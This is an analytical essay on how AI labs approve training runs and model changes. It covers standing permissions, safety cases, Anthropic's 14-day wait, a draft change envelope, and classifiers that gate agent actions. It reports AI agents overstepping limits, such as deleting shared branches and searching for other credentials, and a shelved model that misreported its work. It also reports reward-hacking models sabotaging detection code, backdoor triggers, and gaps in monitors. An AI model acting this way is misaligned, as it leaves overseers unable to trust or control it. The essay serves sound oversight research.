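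OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, comes closest to describing standing permission. OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. It records why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Those conditions could serve as the limits of a standing permission if somebody watches for them.

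For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI updates its published risk report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification, such as further training that materially changes what the model can do. It also reviews every six months whether its most capable models need a new report. It considers a new report unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exception is hard to justify on safety grounds, because people will keep using the old model in the meantime. OpenAI also decides what "materially" means, much as a nuclear plant's engineers decide what "minimal" means, but its framework has no equivalent of the nuclear industry's numerical guides.

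Under Google DeepMind's framework, when a model reaches an alert threshold, a body such as the company's AGI Safety Council reviews and approves the response plan, according to the passage quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison. A training run that sets off no alert would not trigger this review.

### Who decides what

The table combines the two companies' frameworks with their later statements. "Left open" refers to what these published rules don't settle.

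| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a large run | The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development decisions | Safeguards during development at the Critical level; sandboxed training | Which runs are relevant at Anthropic; who authorizes a start at OpenAI |
| Restart after an incident | No specific rule | Response teams investigate and contain; in August, a separate assessment of each workload | Who gives the final permission |
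| Internal use | Review before deployment; published analysis within 30 days if risks are significantly greater | Safety review before leaving the research stage | Who can refuse |
| Release | The officer approves relevant decisions; published analysis if the model is significantly more capable | The advisory group recommends, leadership decides, a board committee oversees | What counts as significantly more capable at Anthropic |
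| Routine update | Similar models can share one analysis | Lighter tests "from time to time"; a new report after a material change | Who decides that an update is routine |

Both companies describe release in the most detail and routine updates in the least, though routine updates are the most numerous changes and the ones agents are most likely to propose. This emphasis makes sense if the danger comes mainly from public use, but less sense when the company's own research agents use the model first, because a flawed version could then affect its successors before anyone outside has access to it.

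Executives intervene in individual decisions that their frameworks leave vague. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. The company also held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model. It has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. People with the power to say no made these decisions case by case, but when to resume depends largely on whether the company itself is satisfied.

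### Restarting work after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's restart in August is the best-documented example of a laboratory approving research work item by item. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It later restored code execution in a more restricted form and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. Many remained paused until engineers had moved them to more secure environments.

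The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards. Doing the smaller runs first is useful because they provide evidence about the large one, but that evidence is incomplete, since a model may learn to do things in a longer run that it did not learn in a shorter one.

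OpenAI also set a rule for stopping work. An automated system monitors models' activity and is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert about a serious security violation is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This differs from a "proceed unless stopped" rule, under which a change goes ahead if a reviewer is missing. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. A laboratory that pre-approves many changes would need some protection of this kind, and any comparison should weigh the added computing against the hours that reviewers save.

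### Safety cases for training

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. *Safety Systems*, OpenAI's index of its safety work, describes it as initial guidelines covering technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning but not to a model's internal or external deployment. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes their three parts.

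The first part is alignment training, which aims to make a model act as its developers intend. OpenAI recommends that developers use agents and manual review to clean the training tasks, so that the model doesn't score well by cheating. Developers should also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set a rate at which training must stop. Automated graders should not see the model's written step-by-step reasoning, because training could then teach the model to write reasoning that scores well but hides what it is doing.

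The second part is containment. Developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes using checkpoints (intermediate versions of the model saved during training), after analysing whether this is safe. They should also keep records of agents' activity in storage that nobody can alter. The third part is monitoring. A live system should alert an on-call person and automatically pause a run before it does harm.

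These are recommendations, and OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star we are building towards". It warned that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. By November, the company said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also said that holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra was part of pacing its work to meet its safety standards. These measures are stricter than before, but they fall short of a published rule that no reinforcement-learning run may continue without an accepted safety case. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought full implementation would be far better than current practice.

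It is also hard to make a safety case for training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to the deployment of a system, while *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends them to development, including training and fine-tuning. Unlike a finished system, a model in training keeps changing while people assess it, so tests from the first day may be poor evidence about the model on the tenth. The safety case therefore has to rely heavily on containment and monitoring, with new tests as the run goes on.

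Safety cases can serve as either individual approval or pre-approval, depending on how much each one covers. If every run needs its own safety case, which a reviewer must accept before the run starts or continues, the laboratory is approving runs individually. If one safety case covers a series, such as all runs on the same base model in the same sandbox, the laboratory has pre-approved that series. A safety case for a method would give even broader approval, permitting any run that used the method, perhaps on a much more capable model than its writers had in mind.

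OpenAI's three parts don't settle whether to approve training runs as a class or individually. Many runs can use the same sandbox, protected records and monitoring system, so repeating the argument for them each time would be wasteful. But the training tasks and scoring differ between runs, and a general argument can't show that a particular set of tasks doesn't reward cheating. The most practical arrangement is probably a shared case for the infrastructure and a short supplement for each run.

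Suppose 20 of the invented laboratory's 50 medium changes each week are new reinforcement-learning runs, and a full safety case takes 40 hours to write. Writing a separate case for each run would take 800 hours a week, almost four times as long as properly reviewing all 400 changes. If the runs shared one case and each needed only a two-hour supplement, the weekly work would fall to 40 hours after the shared case was written.

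Sharing a case across runs saves effort but brings back the problem of classification, because someone must decide whether the next run still fits the case. A new model might escape a sandbox that contained last month's model. OpenAI uses its strongest models to attack its sandboxes, which would help as long as a successful escape ended permission for every run that relied on the same sandbox.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

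Anthropic took a different approach on 30 November 2026, when Amodei published an essay on limiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems that then do the same. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for "research aimed at furthering the development of upcoming models", according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). The Straits Times reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days but argued that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor at once. He said Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

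The effect depends on how quickly one model can help produce the next. If that takes *T* days and the wait is *w* days, the largest number of generations in a year is

365 / (*T* + *w*)

| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

The 14-day wait would barely slow a laboratory that takes 120 days to build each generation of models. If AI systems began to build their successors in seven days, the wait would cut the number of generations a year by two thirds, and would limit it to 26 however fast the research became. The calculation overstates the slowdown, because the previous model can keep working on the next one during the wait.

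The 14-day wait begins after training, but developers can use checkpoints before training ends. The wait also might not apply to a model that is only slightly better than the last one, since it might not count as advancing the frontier. A series of such models could then add up to a large improvement without a wait.

### Safety work as a pre-approved class

The wait applies to research on developing future models, so Anthropic can use a new model for safety and security work from the first day. This is reasonable because a new model may be the best tool for finding weaknesses in the company's systems, and a delay that also stopped defensive work would waste much of the time it was meant to provide. Amodei said that postponing pretraining had let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

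The exemption is a pre-approved class defined by the purpose of the work. The nuclear rule instead classifies a change by its effects, and an FDA plan lists specific modifications and the tests they must pass. An inspector can use evidence to check whether a change meets either standard. A purpose is harder to check because the person or agent proposing the work supplies much of the evidence for it.

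Using a new model to repair the company's network is clearly security work, while using it to choose the data for the next pretraining run clearly isn't. Much of ordinary alignment research is harder to classify. OpenAI's guidelines correctly treat cleaning up training tasks that reward cheating as a safety measure. But a model that can't cheat on its spreadsheet tasks has to learn how to use spreadsheets, so the same work would also make the next model more capable. Better tests, more reliable graders and training that makes models follow instructions also improve both safety and capability.

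Someone therefore has to decide what counts as safety work. The Responsible Scaling Officer would be an obvious choice, since they already rule on how to interpret Anthropic's policy. If research teams classify their own projects, a team that would otherwise lose two weeks has a strong reason to emphasise the safety benefits of its work. The team can do this honestly, because the benefits are often real.

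A person could check every claim to the exemption without much effort. During the 14 days, the hypothetical laboratory's agents would propose 800 changes. If they claimed the exemption for 100 small changes among these, a reviewer could spend 15 minutes on each and finish in 25 hours. The decisions would still require judgment, but a person without a stake in the project would make them.

A rule about results would be easier to enforce. Anthropic could let the new model do any safety work but forbid anyone to use the resulting data, code or scoring to build the next model until the wait was over. An inspector could check this from records, without knowing what anyone intended. The rule would delay useful safety improvements to the next model by at most two weeks. Anthropic may be able to collect the evidence, because it already plans to log all its critical AI development activities and have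 AI analyse them, under a goal it calls "eyes on everything".

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to secure environments first, but still required it to meet the new security standards. Giving safety research priority is less risky than exempting it from the standards, although teams still have an incentive to label their work as safety research.

### Thresholds, waiting periods and human approval

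Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposals, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They want common standards that limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, which could be adjusted as confidence in safety techniques grows. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate each time its models were about to pass a set capability threshold. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its capabilities grew far beyond what people can understand.

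Their proposal requires evidence at each threshold, whereas Anthropic's waiting period only requires time to pass. But they leave open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. If each company judged its own evidence, the arrangement would be similar to section 50.59, except that there would be no inspectors.

The choice of measure also matters. OpenAI favours perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, combined with other evaluations. For a text of *N* pieces to which the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

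(1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*N*)

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Lower perplexity is better. The number depends on the text and how a laboratory divides it into pieces, so two companies' figures may not be comparable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that comparison is difficult and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to produce those gains. If a threshold were based mainly on perplexity, the runs that OpenAI wants to cover with safety cases could therefore proceed under standing permission.

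An older proposal is stricter than either company's. In 2024, scientists at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western researchers, called for explicit human approval before any AI system improves itself. OpenAI wrote that "fully autonomous" self-improvement is not happening and that the company should not pursue it until it can do so safely, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. This narrower restriction would not cover work that an AI leads while a person watches, though such work could still improve the next model.

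Anthropic's wait does not meet the Beijing standard by itself, since nobody has to approve anything on the fifteenth day. Case-by-case approval would meet it most clearly. Pre-approval could arguably meet it too, because a person who approves a class of changes has explicitly approved the changes in it. But that argument is convincing only if the class is narrow enough for the person to have understood what they were permitting. They could reasonably claim that understanding if they had approved retraining on vetted spreadsheets under a fixed computing budget, but not if they had approved "safety work" by a model that nobody had yet studied.

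## Setting the limits of a pre-approved class of model changes

A pre-approved class of model changes needs limits that another person can check without asking what anyone intended. These limits can cover six things: computing power, data, the training objective, tools and network access, the people who use the resulting model, and the model's measured behaviour after the change. The first five describe what goes into a change, and the last describes its effects.

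### Limits on inputs

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. For most language models, a good estimate is

FLOP ≈ 6 × *parameters* × *tokens*

where tokens are the pieces of text in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning the same model on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes 1.8 × 10¹⁸, or one five-millionth as much. A compute limit keeps a pretraining run from passing as a fine-tune, but it doesn't distinguish good examples from bad ones.

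A laboratory can limit training data by listing approved files and recording a cryptographic hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. This is more reliable than listing approved suppliers, because a supplier can later send different data. But an agent can still choose an unrepresentative subset of the approved files, and the list doesn't show what a model will learn from them.

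The training objective is whatever training rewards. Software can confirm that the tasks and scoring code match an approved version, but an approved scoring rule may still reward cheating that nobody noticed. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, suggests avoiding reinforcement-learning tasks that encourage sabotage-like behaviour and not training a model's written reasoning to look aligned. An inspector can check the second from the training settings, but checking the first requires judgment about every task.

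For tools and access, the laboratory can compare lists of permissions before and after the change and test whether the model can reach anything it shouldn't. Such lists don't show which permissions are dangerous in combination. An agent that can read confidential files and send email can leak the files, even if each permission looks harmless on its own. A more capable model may also do more damage with the same permissions.

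Limits on users are easy to check from account records, but they don't control where the model's output goes. If ten employees use an experimental model to write training examples, its mistakes can reach every customer of the next version.

### Limits on results

Limits on measured behaviour are closest to what the laboratory cares about. The hypothetical laboratory can require that a new version score at least as well as the baseline on spreadsheet tasks and refuse the same dangerous requests. But the scores don't exist until training ends, so a pre-approved class needs input limits to determine whether a run may start, and result limits to determine whether anyone may use the new version.

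Tests also cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. If a model gives no harmful answers to *n* independent questions, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of harmful answers is below about 3/*n*, or 0.1% for 3,000 questions. This bound applies only to questions like those in the test, and only if the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test question.

### Compute and time as triggers for new tests

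Laboratories have mostly used input limits to decide when a model needs new tests, not whether training may go ahead. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, dated December 2023 in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled. Effective compute adjusts for better methods, so it quadruples if a laboratory doubles its computing power and adopts a method that needs half as much for the same result.

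Anthropic's early policy used a larger multiple and a time limit, requiring a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after three months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the period to six months because the shorter one had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no good way to measure the effect of those improvements.

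The time limit restricts improvements that a compute limit would miss, since a laboratory can improve a model a great deal with little extra training. But a fixed period allows more change as research speeds up. If Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it used to, as METR estimated, six months of work could bring as much improvement as a year once did.

Other companies chose different intervals, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The South Korean company Naver aimed to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold, and computing power could serve as an indicator of that rise. Microsoft ran a preliminary assessment at least every six months and a deeper one for any model that showed frontier capabilities.

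Anthropic's current policy has dropped the fourfold rule. In addition to its regular reports, the company publishes a new analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed. The version of Google DeepMind's framework that METR quotes requires another risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. OpenAI's framework covers "incremental updates" that bring unexpectedly large increases in capability, as well as significant changes in how people can use a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it.

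These newer triggers are closer to the real concern than a multiple of compute, but a company has to test an update to find out whether it needs testing. The practical answer is to run quick automated tests on every update and more extensive ones when the quick tests show a jump in capability. This approach would still miss a model that has become more willing to cause harm without becoming more capable.

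### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union has separate rules for the original developer of a general-purpose model and for companies that modify someone else's. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another's model takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and those duties cover only the modification. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk (roughly, one of the most advanced) and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. For the 100-billion-parameter model above, the threshold would be 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over a million times the compute used in the small fine-tune.

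This threshold determines who has to file documents and doesn't measure safety. It doesn't apply to the original developer. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that anything the developer later does to a model counts as part of that model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, but it bases its enforcement on them.

For developers of the most advanced models, the more useful rules are in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. A developer that signs the Code runs lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points it chooses. The trigger points can depend on elapsed time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access, the tools available, or the computing power the model uses to answer.

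OpenAI's rule on updating its risk reports follows the Code, which requires a full reassessment when something has "materially undermined" the argument that a model's risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include changes in what a model can do or tends to do, access to more tools, a serious incident or near miss, and evidence that earlier tests were inaccurate. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the reassessment before offering the change on the market. In other cases, it has a "reasonable" time to finish after learning of the problem.

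The Code therefore requires assessment in advance if the public will get the changed model, but not necessarily if only the company's own research agents will. Like OpenAI's framework, it sets no numerical threshold for "materially". Developers also give the EU's AI Office a description of the techniques they intend to use on the model over the next six months, including the use of other AI models. This description resembles the first part of an FDA plan, but submitting it doesn't get any changes approved in advance.

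### Small changes with large effects

Compute limits may not protect a laboratory well, because small amounts of training sometimes have large effects, as Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for ordinary programming help and the assistant supplied code with an undisclosed security flaw. Then they asked the model about unrelated subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

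On eight questions the researchers had selected, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example praising Nazis or proposing to enslave people. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

The comparison groups suggest why this is hard to prevent with a rule about data. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a class on security. That insecure code was equally flawed, so the harm came from what the flaws implied about the assistant. An automated check that looked only for insecure code would treat the requested code the same as the code that caused the harm.

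In another version, the examples contained flawed code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the user's message. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent. A laboratory that didn't know the phrase could ask the model 3,000 questions and quite possibly see no misaligned answers.

In *Nature* in January 2026, the researchers reported misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases, with higher rates in more capable models. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) examined the cause in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* and found that a model can learn only the narrow bad habit if training also penalises changes in its behaviour elsewhere. Without that penalty, it tends to learn general misalignment, which is the more stable and efficient solution. They also note that experts surveyed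 before the original result failed to predict it, so an individual reviewer might well have approved the fine-tune too.

Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks that allowed them. The model learned to cheat, and when asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent, so a laboratory that tested only conversations would have missed the problem.

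Training data can also pass on a trait that isn't visible in it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain number sequence and fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the rest. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the numbers came from a misaligned model, the copy gave misaligned answers nearly 10% of the time, even though they had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

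The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models. The researchers' mathematical explanation is that models with the same starting parameters respond to training in related ways. If one model has moved slightly from that starting point and a second is trained to imitate its output, on any subject, a small enough training step can't move the second model away from what the first learned. This explanation covers only tiny steps, but the experiments found the effect in ordinary fine-tuning. A laboratory meets the condition for the effect when its agents write training data for other versions of the same model.

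The researchers designed these experiments to produce bad behaviour, so the results don't show how often routine fine-tuning causes it. The original insecure code was also harmful data that a careful laboratory could exclude. But a fine-tune can stay within limits on compute, file format and share of the data mix and still change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of its training data. An envelope for fine-tuning should therefore require tests on unrelated subjects, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Because a model with this problem can still pass such tests, the envelope also needs rules about where the training data came from. Tests have missed subtler changes too. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users.

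### Wording that permits more than its author meant

Even a limit on the right thing can fail because of its wording. This often happens with the standing permissions that Claude Code users write for themselves. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. It says 5% allow any command outright and another 43% have rules that are practically equivalent. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, about 97% of the people with a standing permission had in effect allowed every command. The share of users with such permissions was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

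The equivalent rules typically allow any command that begins with the name of a programming language, such as Python. But a Python program can delete files, send data over the internet or run any other command, so such a rule limits only the first word of the agent's command.

Auto mode ignores allow-rules this broad until the user switches to another mode. It also has "hard denies", which are actions its automated check is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. To do one of these, a person has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own hard denies.

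Limits on model changes can fail in the same way. "Data from the company's internal documents" may no longer be a safe limit once an agent starts writing those documents. "Minor edits to the system prompt" would permit deleting the word "not", which could reverse an instruction. Before signing an envelope, the reviewer should ask a colleague, and probably a capable model as well, to find the most harmful change that its wording allows.

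### A draft envelope for 340 small changes

The numbers in this envelope are as invented as the laboratory. A small change is pre-approved if it meets all six limits:

1. Compute: a fine-tune uses no more than one hundred-thousandth of the model's original training compute.
2. Data: every file matches the hash of a file that a reviewer has vetted, and no source's share moves more than five percentage points from the last mix that a reviewer individually approved.
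3. Objective: the model learns to imitate the examples, with no reinforcement learning.
4. Access: tools, networks and passwords stay the same.
5. Users: the same groups use the new version for the same products.
6. Results: no score on a fixed set of sealed tests falls by more than one percentage point from the baseline, and the new version gives no seriously harmful response in 3,000 unrelated tests, including agent tasks.

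A reviewer must individually approve any change on the following list, however good its test results are:

- changes to the tests, the scoring, the monitoring, the records or the envelope;
- training data written by an AI model, unless a reviewer has vetted both the data and the model that wrote it;
- examples of an assistant deceiving or harming its user, even for research;
- training that rewards or penalises the model's written reasoning;
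- edits to any system-prompt instruction about safety, permission or confidentiality.

Good test results can't override these exclusions because each one covers either changes to the evidence itself or changes whose harm the tests could easily miss. For instance, an agent that rewrites the scoring can produce any result.

Suppose an agent proposes raising the share of spreadsheet examples from 5% to 10%, using vetted files that people wrote. The fine-tune meets the first five limits, so it may start. If spreadsheet scores rise, no other score falls by more than a point, and all 3,000 unrelated tests are clean, the new version goes into use without individual review.

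Another agent proposes replacing 2,000 of those examples with clearer ones written by the laboratory's newest internal model, which nobody has vetted for this purpose. The proportions of the mix stay the same, and the resulting model beats the baseline on every test in a trial. The change is still outside the envelope. A reviewer won't detect a hidden trait by reading 2,000 spreadsheets in 15 minutes, so it is more useful to ask whether the model that wrote them is trustworthy. If nobody can answer that, the reviewer could ask for examples from an unrelated base model.

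A third agent proposes changing one line of the system prompt from "Ask before deleting files" to "Ask before deleting files the user may still need". The edit takes no training compute and would probably pass the tests, since they include few files whose value is unclear. But it moves a decision from the user to the model, so the last exclusion applies. An edit to make the model's answers shorter would qualify if it passed the tests.

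The laboratory's reviewers have 20 hours a week left for small changes, and checking one in twenty afterwards takes about four of them. Clearing false reports from the unrelated tests takes nearly two more hours if the automatic grader wrongly reports one response in 10,000 as harmful, because 340 rounds of testing then produce about 100 false reports a week, at a minute each. The remaining 14 hours are enough to review about 55 small changes individually, so the exclusions can send roughly one small change in six to a person before the laboratory needs more reviewers.

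## Whether the AI that proposes a change can classify it

Software can check the draft envelope's limits on compute, files and permissions without any judgment. But deciding whether an edit to the system prompt affects a safety instruction, or whether a training example shows an assistant deceiving its user, requires judging what the words mean. The hypothetical laboratory has to answer such questions for 340 small changes a week. The agent that proposes a change is the obvious candidate to classify it, because it already has the details and can answer in seconds, but it is also the least independent candidate.

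### How a proposer's classification goes wrong

An agent can misjudge what a change will do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account from March 2026, describes coding agents that mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's work for their own. One agent, asked to "cancel my job", picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The effects of training are even harder to judge, and experts surveyed before the insecure-code experiment failed to predict its result.

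An agent can also understand what a change will do but read its permission too broadly. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code repository). The agent began deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another agent met a login error and began searching for other credentials it could use. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents and attributes the examples it gives to models being overeager to finish the task. At the laboratory, an agent with permission to remove duplicate spreadsheets might assume it may also fetch replacements.

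Finally, an agent might recognise that a change belongs outside the envelope but understate it to avoid review. There is less evidence of this. Anthropic wrote in March that it did not then see models pursuing goals of their own in practice, though it tests every model for this before release. OpenAI has since reported a model that gave users false accounts of its own actions, which is closer to this behaviour.

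The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better information about the system helps an agent that misjudges a change's effects, and more precise wording of the permission helps one that reads it too broadly, but neither helps if the agent describes the change falsely.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as a model that could handle long, difficult tasks with little human help, but it dropped the plan in late September because of its own safety tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. One was that it was more deceptive and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done, according to the article as thezvi quotes it.

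The other problem was with what OpenAI calls scope authorization, or staying within what the user has permitted. The model continued tasks without asking and sometimes used outside tools or services even where that might be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope or on reporting its work to the user.

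Both problems would make self-classification less reliable. A model that exceeds its scope will tend to file changes as permitted when they aren't, and a model that misreports its actions will leave a record that hides the mistake. But none of the accounts of the interview includes a rate for either problem, or a claim that the model misreported its work to avoid review. The tests also concerned users' tasks, not changes to AI models.

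GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, an improvement that may help explain the rest. Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. A review is an obstacle for the agent. If training rewards finished tasks but not stopping to ask, the agent may well learn to find reasons why its proposed change is inside the envelope. A laboratory that wants honest classification would have to reward correct referrals as well as completed work.

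The case is also evidence against assuming that a more capable model will classify changes better, as are tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorized attacks on a software supply chain in the institute's simulations. Because the tests measured behavior in a cyber exercise, they provide little evidence of how often a model would misclassify a routine fine-tune.

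### Giving the decision to a second model

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier running on another model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the March version) decides whether the agent can carry out the riskier actions it proposes. Reading files needs no check, and neither does editing files inside the user's project, because the user can review those edits later.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the exact actions the agent proposes. The software removes the agent's explanations, which might otherwise persuade the classifier that a deletion was safe because the user had implicitly approved it. It also removes the results returned by the agent's tools, which could contain instructions that an attacker planted in a web page or file.

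Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the tool results to the classifier's input, but the classifier then caught fewer of the actions that went too far. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The design Anthropic chose also has a drawback. If an agent names a job to cancel, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

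When one agent delegates part of a task to another, the second agent's instructions come from the first, so everything it does looks authorized. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the first agent delegates, while the classifier can still compare the task with what the person asked for. A laboratory whose agents delegate to each other would need the same check, or their permissions could grow slightly with each handover.

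To classify the spreadsheet fine-tune in this way, a second model would receive the envelope, the run's settings and the exact differences between the old and new training files, but not the agent's argument for the changes. It would also need the laboratory's own list of vetted suppliers, not just the agent's label.

### What the second model caught and missed

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second runs only on actions the first flags, reasoning about each at length before making the final decision. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work, 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

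| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data leaks allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts the number of ordinary actions blocked from about 850 to 40 in 10,000, but it also raises the number of overreaching actions let through from three or four to about nine of the 52.

Fifty-two actions is a very small sample. Nine misses would be compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30% (a 95% Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples), even if Anthropic had drawn the actions at random. Instead, it collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. The later study with 1,053 testers, in which the check missed 11%, used clearly dangerous commands,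 so it doesn't establish the miss rate for these subtler cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier took this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

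A laboratory has an advantage here because it can give permission through a written description of the permitted changes rather than a passing remark. The description can state that approval of one change never counts as approval of another. Vague phrases like "minor edits" remove this advantage, because the classifier must again guess what the laboratory has approved.

Anthropic describes auto mode as a large improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who examine every action.

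Suppose the laboratory's proposing agents wrongly file 2% of the 340 small changes, or about seven a week, as inside the envelope, and a second model performs as it did in Anthropic's tests. With both stages, the second model would miss one or two of the seven and wrongly stop one or two good changes. A reviewer would spend less than two hours reading about seven changes. If every first-stage flag went to a person instead, the system would miss about one bad change every two weeks, and reviewers would spend just under nine hours reading 35 changes.

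The reviewers have about 14 hours a week to spare, and the cautious setting would use most of that time. Anthropic chose a different setting to avoid interrupting people during long coding sessions, but a fine-tune can usually wait for a 15-minute review. However, the rates come from coding actions, and a misclassified data mix may be much harder to recognise than a dangerous command.

### AI-drafted screenings at nuclear plants

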